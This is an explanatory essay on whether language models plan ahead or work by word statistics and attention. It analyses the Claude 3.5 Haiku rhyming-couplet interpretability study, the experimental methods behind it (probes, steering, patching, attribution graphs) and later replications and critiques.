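# Do language models plan and reason in steps, or do word statistics and attention explain the evidence?

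## What do the two readings claim?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to each piece that could come next. Researchers who study the inside of these models disagree about how much that step involves. Some hold that a model can select a word well before writing it, then choose the words in between to lead up to it. Others hold that learned patterns of language fully explain the output, with each word following from the ones before it.

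Much of the argument concerns one couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and also makes sense after a carrot. The model may have selected the word only after writing "starving", when one word remained. Or it may have already represented "rabbit" in some form at the end of the first line, before writing "His", in which case "rabbit" could also have influenced the choice of "hunger" and "like".

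The researchers expected the model to choose its rhyme late. Anthropic said their initial guess was that the model wrote word by word without much forethought, and TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that they thought it would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They came to believe that it chooses the rhyme earlier. Judging whether they were right requires a rough understanding of how such a model works and what the available experiments can prove.

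### How a model arrives at the next word

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a comma, or the newline that ends a line of verse (called the line break below). In training, the model learns to estimate P(next token | all earlier tokens), the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

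"Next-token prediction" describes what the model outputs but not how it produces it, so this procedure neither requires a plan nor rules one out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a commenter quoted one of the study's researchers, who argued that predicting the next word really well takes much more than it sounds. The researcher gave the example of the question "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" A good answer starts with "An", which is right only because "astronomer" comes next, so working out "astronomer" first would help a model predict "An". That explains why training on single words might produce planning, but it doesn't show that it did, since the model might just have learned to answer questions of this form with "An".

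Each token position in the model has its own long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this list, so the list, called the residual stream, is a running sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the model's components have added so far. Attention heads add information copied from earlier token positions, so a head at the line break can bring over something about the sound of "grab it". MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers work within a single position and transform the information there. An MLP layer might turn "rhymes with grab it" into a few candidate words.

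An attention head can read only earlier positions in the text, but whatever the model computes at one position remains readable from every later one. This makes a stored plan possible in principle. If the model works out "rabbit" at the line break, it can use that result at the positions where it produces "hunger" and "like".

The numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate an MLP layer in a form that is easier to interpret. The transcoder takes the layer's input h and computes z = f(Wh + b), where W and b are learned numbers and f is a simple function that leaves nearly every entry of z at zero. It then reconstructs the layer's output from z. Each entry of z is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly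 and the words it makes more likely, so a "rabbit" feature is a unit of the transcoder that people have labeled "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder, which spans several layers, with 30 million features. From it they drew attribution graphs, which show how features raised or lowered one another on a single prompt. These graphs describe the transcoder's imitation of the model, so they use them to form hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original model.

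### What probes, steering and patching can prove

The least intrusive method is the probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's activity. If a probe at the line break can tell that the next line will end in "rabbit", the model's activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, even though the task needs no planning. A flexible probe may also memorise its training labels and pick up very little about the model.

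Steering goes further, because researchers change the activity and observe the effect on the output. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, take the average activity at one position over many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token while the model writes. If the next line then ends in a "pain" rhyme, activity at that token can control a word several tokens later. However, the added numbers may put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself, in which case steering controls the rhyme through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

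The position where the intervention works also matters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) splits the original finding into three claims that researchers can test separately: the intervention works at only one position; that position is the line break; and features for the rhyme are active there before the line begins. If an experiment confirms only the first claim, and the position is the last token before the rhyme, the intervention may only be pushing the output directly. That would be consistent with improvisation, in which the model chooses each word when it is due.

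In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on another poem with a different rhyme and copies the activity from one position there into the same position in the original poem. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use the term "causally active planning site" only for a position where such a swap substantially redirects the output towards the other rhyme. A successful swap at the line break is good evidence that the model uses the information there, but weaker evidence about what that information is, because the swap copies everything at that position: the rhyme sound, any candidate words, and whatever else the other poem left behind. Path patching, a related method, changes only what travels along one chosen route, for instance from the first line's last word through a particular attention head to the line break. A failed swap is evidence only against that position in that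 model, since the information may be taking another route.

### What counts as planning

For Hanna and Ameisen, planning requires a single internal representation to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce a specific later token or concept, more than one position ahead (forward planning), and to produce a context in which that later word fits (backward planning). In their standard example, "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" should lead the model to write "an" rather than "a".

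The backward condition is the harder one to meet. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. Hanna and Ameisen would still not count this as planning, because the model would have written the word in between, "is", even without that representation.

Maar and colleagues define the same two terms differently. They define forward planning as creating, at earlier positions, representations that encode properties of a later goal word, and backward planning as using those representations to produce the words in between. Their definition of "successful" planning adds causal conditions: the representations must play a causal part in producing the goal word, and the words in between must make that word more likely.

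These differences can change whether a case counts as planning. If a model represents the rhyme at the line break but nothing later uses it, Maar and colleagues' definition counts this as forward planning, though unsuccessful, while Hanna and Ameisen's does not count it as planning. Or a model might carry only the ending "-ight" and pick between "night" and "light" at the last moment. "Properties of a goal word" covers this case, but "a specific token or concept" covers it only if a rhyme sound counts as a concept. Words in between can also make "rabbit" more likely without "rabbit" having caused them, as "hunger" would in any poem about a carrot.

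The causal wording is more useful in the dispute with the statistical reading, because a sceptic can accept that a model contains information it doesn't use. The planning reading is then the falsifiable claim that a representation at an earlier position causes both the later word and some of the words that lead up to it.

### Four ways to do without a plan

"It's just statistics" is harder to define because people use it to make at least four separate claims. An experiment that refutes one of them may not count against the others.

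The simplest explanation is direct association. Carrots and rabbits appear together in text, and so do hunger and starving animals. By the time the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", these associations have made "rabbit" more likely, the rhyme makes it more likely still, and the model writes it. Lindsey and colleagues started from a hypothesis of this sort, in which features for sound and features for meaning reinforce each other at the last word. If direct association were the full explanation, the model would not need to represent "rabbit" at the line break, and "rabbit" would have no influence on the earlier words in the line. It would fit at the end because a rabbit is a plausible thing to mention in a line about hunger.

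Under late lookup, the model uses attention to find the rhyme only when the line needs its last word. Attention heads at that point go back to "grab it" and copy its sound, and the model picks a word to match. The first line's ending therefore has a large effect on the rhyme, but only at the last moment. If this is right, changing the activity at "grab it" should alter the rhyme even after the second line has begun, while changing the activity at the line break should have no effect. Ma and Rui report this pattern for nearly every model they tested.

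A sceptic can also accept that the line break contains information about the rhyme but deny that this matters. Attention heads there routinely attend to the previous word, so traces of its sound end up at the line break whether or not later computation uses them. Ma and Rui call this "passive attention accumulation" and raise it as an objection to their own probe results. Only an intervention can test this claim of passive carrying.

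The shortcut claim is mostly about questions with an unstated middle step. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could first arrive at Texas and then at Austin, or it could go straight to "Austin" because it met enough similar sentences in training. In Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compared this to asking interview candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it, but now it mostly reveals who has studied the question banks. A model may also use a shortcut and reason in steps at once, as Lindsey and colleagues report for the Dallas question.

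Both readings involve learned associations. If Claude 3.5 Haiku does represent "rabbit" at the line break, it presumably got there through learned links from the sound of "grab it", and perhaps from "carrot". Both readings predict a strong statistical tie between carrots and rabbits. They differ on when that tie takes effect and whether the words between the line break and the rhyme depend on "rabbit" already being represented.

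Attention is also part of the model's computation, so "attention alone explains it" is ambiguous. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the line break controls the rhyme, and Ma and Rui traced the route by which the rhyme reaches the line break to a group of five attention heads. It would be correct to say that attention produced the rhyme in that model, but it would be equally correct for a model whose heads fetch the rhyme at the very end of the line. The first model stores a goal and the second doesn't. To distinguish them, an explanation has to specify which head copies what, from which position to which, and at what point in the line.

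In *Against LLM Reductionism*, Grunewald (2023) objects more broadly to the word "just". He argues that calling a model just a pattern matcher or just a huge lookup table is partly true, but also implies further claims that need their own evidence, such as that the model only memorises and can't handle unfamiliar cases.

### Who holds which view

Lindsey and colleagues make the strongest claim for planning, that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes forwards and backwards. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they present their cases as existence proofs. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and find it in models with as few as one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Hanna and Ameisen make a weaker claim, that simple planning emerges with size in the Qwen-3 family of open models, and they find very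 little of it in couplets. Ma and Rui find that one model out of more than ten relies on the line break. Jacopin finds no plan at the line break in four small models. He reads this as a limit on the original result and does not claim to have refuted it.

The follow-up work isn't all independent of the original study. Emmanuel Ameisen co-wrote both the original and the Qwen-3 paper, and Callum McDougall co-wrote both the original and Maar and colleagues' paper.

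Named defenders of the statistical reading of this couplet are harder to find, but Paul Jorion is one. In his blog post *On the puzzling behavior of generative AIs*, he calls the model's foresight an illusion that comes from sampling under learned constraints, and says that Claude isn't deliberating about rabbits and carrots. The post deserves only modest weight, since its postscript presents it as a synthesis of a conversation with ChatGPT. Jorion also describes a model that generates candidate continuations, "either explicitly or implicitly", scores them for rhyme and topic, and selects the best-fitting sequence. A model that compared whole lines by their endings before writing one would have to represent those endings in advance, which is most of what Hanna and Ameisen mean by planning. Jorion rejects planning "in the human sense", but their definition doesn't mention human planning.

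Other sceptics make broader claims, and the overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several of them. Yildirim and Paul grant language models only "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that make for useful predictions without grounded concepts. Goddu and colleagues deny that current models have genuine beliefs or understanding. These claims could all be true of a model that holds "rabbit" at the line break. A sceptic can also accept the line-break account. In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), the psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak finds a poem by GPT-5 devoid of literary merit and thinks an AI system has no authentic self to express, yet he accepts that account and uses it to explain how a model gets from "away" to "stay".

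Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the most direct argument against planning in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They call language models "n-gram models on steroids" (an n-gram model predicts a word from counts of short word sequences). They argue that a model takes constant time to produce each token, and that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is the yes-or-no question of whether a theorem follows from given premises in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can eventually confirm every theorem that does follow but may run forever on one that doesn't, so no time limit fixed in advance is enough for all cases. A model that answers in one token takes no longer over a hard case than over an easy one, so it can't be working out the answer in general. They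 respond to the objection that a model can write out its steps first by saying that this changes the nature of the prompt.

They also have test results from Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems without a worked example. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, GPT-4 solved one. Kambhampati and colleagues take this as a sign that models retrieve roughly suitable plans from memory instead of making them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test concerns plans that a model writes down. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a later position paper from Kambhampati's group, also concerns what models write. It objects to treating written reasoning as a record of a model's thinking, and leaves aside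 efforts to analyse why such text helps the model.

Maar and colleagues accept that the constant-time argument also bears on hidden planning, but reply that a model may still plan in a limited, heuristic way. They argue that people plan ahead when they speak despite being poor planners in general, and that the rhythm and rhyme of a single line don't require much planning. They add that earlier poetry generators worked with fairly simple tools. But if simple tools can produce rhymes, a good rhyme on the page is no evidence of a plan.

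The reply seems right, though it could go further. Finding a word that rhymes with "grab it" and suits a carrot is a search through a fixed vocabulary, unlike an open-ended proof. Late lookup has to complete that search within the constant time of one token. If the model can do this at the end of the line, the constant-time argument doesn't rule out doing it at the line break, several words earlier.

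## How much can word statistics and attention do without a plan?

A sceptic needs an account that gets from "grab it" to "rabbit" without storing the word along the way. The n-gram model, the oldest statistical model of language, can't provide one. Its probabilities are ratios of counts from a body of text:

P(next word | previous n − 1 words) = count(previous n − 1 words, then the next word) / count(previous n − 1 words)

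Words further back don't affect the model's prediction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the realistic limit at n = 4 or 5, because no body of text is large enough to contain most longer sequences. With n = 5, a model would predict the last word of Claude's couplet from only "was like a starving". Including "carrot" would require n = 13, and both counts would then almost certainly be zero, at least in text from before Anthropic published the couplet.

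A statistical account of the rhyme therefore needs a longer reach, which attention supplies.

### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote attention in a form that separates its two jobs. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.) Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j. Apart from a scaling constant, an attention head working at position i computes

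A(i, j) = softmax over j of [(Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)]

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) O V xⱼ

where j runs over all positions up to i, and Q, K, V and O are matrices of learned numbers. The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

The first equation compares the current position with each earlier one and gives the best matches the most weight. In the second, O and V determine what the head adds to the current position from each position it attends to. In the couplet, the first equation might direct attention from "starving" back to "grab it", and the second might turn the sound information there into higher scores for "rabbit" and "habit".

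An attention layer chooses which tokens to attend to and copies information from them. To see how separate these two jobs are, Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run's scores for the next token are a sum of contributions from the individual tokens, and the rest of the computation goes into setting the attention weights.

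### Tables of associated words

A model with no attention layers can use only the current token to predict the next one, so at best it learns a table of word pairs, in which "Barack" leads to "Obama". Elhage and colleagues show that one attention layer, without MLP layers, adds tables of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the two together make more likely. In one of their examples, "Israel" appears earlier and "K" is the current token, which raises the score of "nes", as in "Knesset".

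With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for the copying half of a single head has around 2.5 billion entries. Many heads do something simple, though. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, making a token more likely because it, or something similar, had already appeared. The researchers compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database. Such a model is about as close as a neural network gets to the popular picture of a machine that looks up associated words.

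The equivalence is not quite exact, because a head's attention weights have to add up to 1. If a head attends strongly to "cake", it has less attention left for "carrot", so the boost from "carrot" depends on what else is in the text. This competition lets a head respond to some combinations of earlier words in ways that no list of separate skip-trigrams could reproduce.

An attention head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. When the current token is "in" or "at", the head attends to "keep" and copies information from that token alone, which raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their models' weights. They express the limitation as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the next. No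 term links b and c, although the table of word pairs can partly offset the errors by favouring "in mind" over "in bay".

*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) describes the same error as the use of pairwise terms in place of a three-way interaction, and proposes a modified attention that scores triplets directly. In ordinary language models, adding layers is another way to avoid the error.

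### What a second layer adds

A second attention layer can use the results of the first. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, this mainly produced induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. If A was followed by B and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B.

It takes two heads to do this. A head in the first layer copies to each position the identity of the token just before it. A head in the second layer then searches for a position whose stored predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token it finds there. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, this helps the model complete "Dursley", which its vocabulary splits into pieces, once the name has already occurred. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where no learned knowledge of which words go together could have helped.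 (The researchers later found a software bug that had hidden some of the links between heads in one diagram. The corrected version shows that some induction heads also draw on a head that covers the last several tokens.)

Elhage and colleagues describe the two-layer model as "much more like a computer program running an algorithm" than a set of lookup tables. But a sceptic can reasonably describe induction heads as statistical too. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained transformers on sequences in which each item depends only on a fixed number of items before it. Their induction heads behaved like n-gram models that count within the prompt instead of the training data. The heads combined exact matches with partial ones, giving much more weight to longer overlaps, which resembles a classical technique for smoothing sparse counts. *What One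 Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent such heads, however many earlier items the next item depends on.

An induction head stores and reuses a result about a token that has already appeared, and a plan for a rhyme would use the same kind of storage for a word that has not appeared yet.

### A toy rabbit

Anthropic points out that the couplet's second line has to rhyme and make sense at the same time. Adding up scores at the last word is enough to meet both requirements without forethought, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

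Suppose the model has written "His hunger was like a starving" and only three words could come next. Attention adds one contribution from "carrot" and another from "grab it".

| Candidate | From "carrot" | From "grab it" | Total score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.85 |
| habit | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 14.9 | 0.14 |
| cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

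"Rabbit" easily gets the highest probability, and the whole calculation takes place at the last word. The softmax turns sums of scores into products of odds. "Carrot" alone would make "rabbit" about 7 times as likely as "cake", and "grab it" alone would make it about 12 times as likely, so together they make it about 90 times as likely. Adding the scores works here because each cue favours "rabbit" regardless of the other. The "keep" example is harder because the right effect of "keep" depends on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

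Real models contain plausible sources for both contributions. The link from "carrot" to "rabbit" is the kind of association that *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives from the training process. The paper shows that, early in training, the weights of an attention-only transformer are close to simple combinations of three statistics: which token directly follows which, which tokens are interchangeable because similar tokens precede them, and which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. With a small learning rate η, the weights that turn the residual stream into next-token scores grow in proportion to η, those that control what to copy in proportion to η², and those that control which tokens to attend to in proportion to η⁴, so the model learns word pairs first and where to attend last. The proof covers only the early phase, but in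 the paper's experiments the weights stayed close to these combinations beyond it.

Linking "grab it" to a rhyme requires information about sound. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) found this information in Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. One attention head attends from the last token of a rhyming prompt to the word that must be rhymed, and moves information about that word's sound. Two other heads had nearly identical attention patterns. With all three switched off, the model couldn't produce a single rhyming token, but it could rhyme with any one of them left on. This is good evidence that a model can find a rhyme at the moment it needs one, but it doesn't show that models wait until then to choose a rhyme when they write a whole line of verse.

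### What the toy predicts for the other words

In the toy account, when the model chooses "like", the fourth word of the line, it can add up contributions from "carrot", "grab it", "His", "hunger" and "was", but not from "rabbit", which it hasn't computed yet. "Like" might still be a good choice, since "was like" is a common phrase and poems often use similes.

It is tempting to test this by checking whether "like" is more common in lines that end in "rabbit". That test can't work. Let r stand for the word that will eventually end the line. By the ordinary rules of probability,

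P(like | text so far) = Σᵣ P(r | text so far) × P(like | r, text so far)

A model could work out the right-hand side by first representing the likely endings and then choosing words to suit them. Another model could learn the left-hand side directly, as an association between the first line and "like". If both have learned the statistics perfectly, they give "like" exactly the same probability.

The two models respond differently when a researcher removes "rabbit" from their activity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three endings already have the probabilities in the table when the second line begins, and that "like" has a probability of 0.4 in lines ending in "rabbit" and 0.1 in lines ending in "habit" or "cake". Both models give "like" a probability of about 0.36. If the researcher removes "rabbit" at the line break, the model that works through the endings has only "habit"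 and "cake" left, so its probability for "like" drops to 0.1, while the model with the direct association stays at about 0.36.

The last word gives a second test. Under late lookup, removing "rabbit" at the line break shouldn't affect the last word, but removing it at the last position should raise the probability of "habit" to about 0.94, which would give "His hunger was like a starving habit". The line would still rhyme, but it would make less sense because the words before the rhyme would be the same. Interventions like those Lindsey and colleagues made on Claude 3.5 Haiku can therefore distinguish between the accounts, which isn't possible from the finished couplet alone.

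### How closely do real models follow n-gram counts?

Kambhampati and colleagues' phrase "n-gram models on steroids" suggests the simpler check of comparing a real model's predictions with n-gram counts from its training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, did this with small transformers. His rules looked at up to the last seven tokens and could keep each one, drop it or treat it as a wildcard, which gave 378 distinct rules. For every prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The chosen rule's top word matched the model's 78–79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and 65–68% on Wikipedia.

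These are high figures for such simple rules, but Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer. A single fixed rule, which always used the longest recent sequence found in the training data, matched only 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. A mechanism would have to select the right rule in advance, so Nguyen calls his rules descriptive and not explanatory. He says that a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics goes well beyond them. Even the couplet would be beyond them, because the seven tokens before "rabbit" go back no further than the line break.

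*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports an even higher figure. Across more than 1,400 snapshots of models during training, three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models gave to words: a word's overall frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. This is the best quantitative support for the statistical reading, but it is also what we would expect if most words in most sentences are fairly routine, since a plan for a rhyme would affect only a few words in a few kinds of text. The test items were words in single sentences of ordinary web text, so the result provides very little evidence about couplets. Michaelov and colleagues also note that there is no direct evidence that similarity in meaning plays a causal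 role in the models' predictions.

Their results also show that models' predictions become less like those of short n-grams as training goes on, especially in larger models. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) finds a similar effect of size in Pythia, a family of open research models. The correlation between the models' predictions and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. But the match Nguyen found on TinyStories barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, perhaps because he could pick a different rule for each prediction.

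Simple association seems to be enough for some tasks. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares two OLMo 2 models with counts from their public training data. On a task testing which verb tense they associate with a given year, the models' choices followed the distribution in that data. A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would be the same type of shortcut.

The phrase "following the statistics" becomes unclear for longer contexts. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) points out that well-trained networks estimate the statistics of long n-grams better than counting does. Counting fails because most long sequences never occur in the training data, so a network has to generalise from other text. The result can fairly be called "statistics", but that label doesn't identify the computation that produced it, which could include a plan.

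### Steps that the tables leave out

The toy example also leaves out some work that a real model has to do. "Grab it" adds 2.5 to "rabbit" whenever the model attends to it, including right after "His", where a rhyme would be useless. The model therefore has to detect that the line is about to end. In a one-layer model, a head can base this only on the current token and its position, and "starving" is weak evidence that a line is ending. Distance from the line break would be a rough guide. Earlier layers would have to compute the line's rhythm or grammar before the head could use either.

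The model also has to work out the rhyme sound before an attention head can copy it. A head that copied only from "it" would also raise the probability of "sit" and "bit", so the model has to combine "grab" and "it" to get "rabbit" and "habit". A first-layer head could copy information about "grab" to the position of "it", much as in an induction head, and an MLP layer could then turn the pair into a rhyme sound. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their main analysis, though these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

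Without planning, a model could work out the sound of "grab it", detect the end of the line and only then look for a word that fits. This multi-step version of late lookup is the strongest statistical account, and it is much harder to refute than a table of associated words. But it doesn't explain the influence of "rabbit" on "like". To do so, it would need extra steps in which the model computes "rabbit" early and uses it to choose "like", which is what the planning account already claims.

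## What did the rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku find?

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line about the carrot, took the most likely token at each step, and got the line about the starving rabbit. When they looked for the activity that had made "rabbit" the most likely last word, they found an important part of it at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected something close to late lookup, in which nothing resembling "rabbit" would need to appear in the model's activity until the line was nearly over.

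### Tracing back from "rabbit"

Researchers build an attribution graph by working backwards from the model's output. For this couplet, they found the features that raised the score of "rabbit", then the features that activated those, and so on back to the prompt. They dropped features and links that contributed little, and grouped similar features by hand.

At the last token before the rhyme, some features directly promote the word "rabbit", which late lookup would also predict. But these features receive input from the line break. Features at "it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". Those rhyme features then activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds in the candidates, such as the "ab" in "grab", which may help the model match both syllables.

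"Habit" is more informative here than "rabbit", because "carrot" could have activated a "rabbit" feature by simple association, without regard to rhyme, and the feature might have lingered. Carrots have no particular connection with habits, so the obvious reason for "habit" to be active is that it rhymes with "grab it". The model had apparently begun to work on the rhyme before the line started, which direct association at the last word doesn't explain.

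Candidate rhymes might still collect passively at the line break, without affecting anything later. Claude 3.5 Haiku often keeps information on line breaks and punctuation. In the same study, for example, features for harmful requests often fire on the line breaks that follow a user's message. The graph does contain links from the candidates to the end of the line, but these links are only a hypothesis until someone tests them by changing the candidates in the model itself.

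### Steering at each position

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the candidate words and rhyme features at the line break, or injected different ones, the probability of the last word changed substantially.

To find out where steering mattered, they then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, measuring the probability that the model would predict a different last word. Steering had an effect only at the line break. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it played the same role as "rabbit" did here, and it responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

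For this couplet, later steps used the candidates at the line break, because changing them changed the last word. The result is also hard to reconcile with the strictest version of late lookup, in which the model ignores the line break and gets its rhyme from "grab it" once it reaches "starving". The researchers had not altered "grab it", so under that version the model should still have predicted "rabbit".

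The lack of an effect at other positions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The steering did not target the features that are relevant at other positions, which are sound features at "it" and features that directly promote "rabbit" as the next word at "starving". A better test of late lookup would change the sound features at "it" after the second line has begun, or prevent later positions from reading them. On the current evidence, the model may well combine a stored candidate with a second lookup of "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel in almost every prompt they investigated, so a mixture would be unsurprising.

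The size of the effect relative to the intervention is also hard to judge. Jacopin points out that the study reports no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, and that the test of positions covers only one poem. He found that the best strength varied by a factor of 25 across his own combinations of model and transcoder, so the missing strengths matter to anyone trying to repeat the experiment.

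### From "rabbit" back to "like"

A stored candidate could determine the last word without influencing the words before it. In the larger Qwen-3 models, for example, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by steering, but the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it more likely. To test whether the candidate rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku also influences the earlier words, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, starting from "like".

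The same "rabbit" features at the line break appear in this graph. They activate a group of features that usually precede comparisons, such as "like a", which in turn promote "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the model itself, the model replaced the transition with one that suited "habit".

A direct association between the first line and "like" would not produce this change. At least on this couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved like the toy example's model that worked through possible endings.

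The researchers also repeated their interventions and had the model rewrite the whole second line, sampling 500 lines for each experiment. The model restructured the line to end on a word that matched the intervention. With "rabbit" suppressed, it could write a line that led naturally to "habit", whereas late lookup would produce "starving habit". With 500 samples, the random error in any estimated probability is at most about 4 percentage points, but all the samples come from the same poem.

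A sceptic could question what the "rabbit" features represent. People choose their labels, and Lindsey and colleagues note that features often stand for specific combinations of concepts. These features might represent a general theme of small, hungry animals, in which case the model would plan the theme in advance but not the last word. Suppressing them would make the model less likely to write an animal comparison. When it then looked for a rhyme near the end of the line, it would choose "habit" because that word suited a line without animals.

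This alternative is harder to dismiss than the simple word-association account. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" could test it. The words of the new line should change again if the "habit" feature at the line break had been guiding them, but stay much the same if the model had only lost its animal theme and was finding "habit" at the end of the line.

Even on the theme account, something at the line break would still influence both "like" and the last word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows for a concept as well as a specific token, so the remaining question would be whether the model had planned for "rabbit" or for something more general that "rabbit" happened to fit.

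### "Rabbit" and "green" in 25 poems

Lindsey and colleagues also tested injection on a random sample of 25 poems. They injected the features for "rabbit" and "green", presumably at the line break as before. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

If the researchers generated one line per word for each poem, there were 50 lines and 35 successes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. This treats the lines as independent, but each poem would have supplied two of them. If the two lines from a poem always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample would be 25, and the interval would widen to roughly 50% to 84%. The effect is clearly common under either assumption, since very few couplets would end in "rabbit" by chance.

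An injected word can override the rhyme. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." Neither line rhymes with "light". If the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, by looking back at the first line, it should have found one, because "light" was still in the text. The injection test therefore adds to the carrot couplet's evidence against pure late lookup.

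The experiment provides less support for the claim that the model composes the whole line to suit its ending. "Meadow's verdant" leads up to "green" very well, and "lone white" is a reasonable approach to "rabbit". But in a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words don't seem to have been chosen to lead to "green". In the "rabbit" version of the same poem, the bot chats like a rabbit, which is grammatical but not much better prepared. The researchers selected these lines from the successes, so the lines can't show how often the model prepared for the injected word and how often it merely appended it.

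One of the lines the paper lists as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". This may be a slip, or the count may have included close synonyms. The feature seems to have influenced that line more through the idea of the animal than through the word "rabbit", which slightly favours the theme account.

### Is injecting a word like adding it to the prompt?

A sceptic can object that injecting the "green" feature shows only that the model can write towards an ending it has been given, not that it chooses endings on its own. If a user asked for a second line ending in "green", Claude would probably write about a meadow, and the same objection would apply. In the experiment, the researchers put the concept of green into the model's activity, and the model wrote a line to fit it. Attention could then raise the scores of "meadow" and "verdant" by ordinary association with "green".

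Injection is still informative despite this comparison. If it only made a word more prominent, the word might appear anywhere in the line, but in the published examples it appears at the end. By contrast, Jacopin found that in some small open models, a word injected at the line break often appeared as the first word of the new line. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to have a mechanism that treats a concept at the line break as an ending for the next line. Injection can't establish whether the model uses that mechanism when nothing is injected.

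The injected signal for "green" may also have been much stronger than any the model would ever produce unaided. In another experiment from the same study, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for antonyms with features for synonyms, and had to set the synonym features to six times their natural activity. "Green" may have needed a similar boost.

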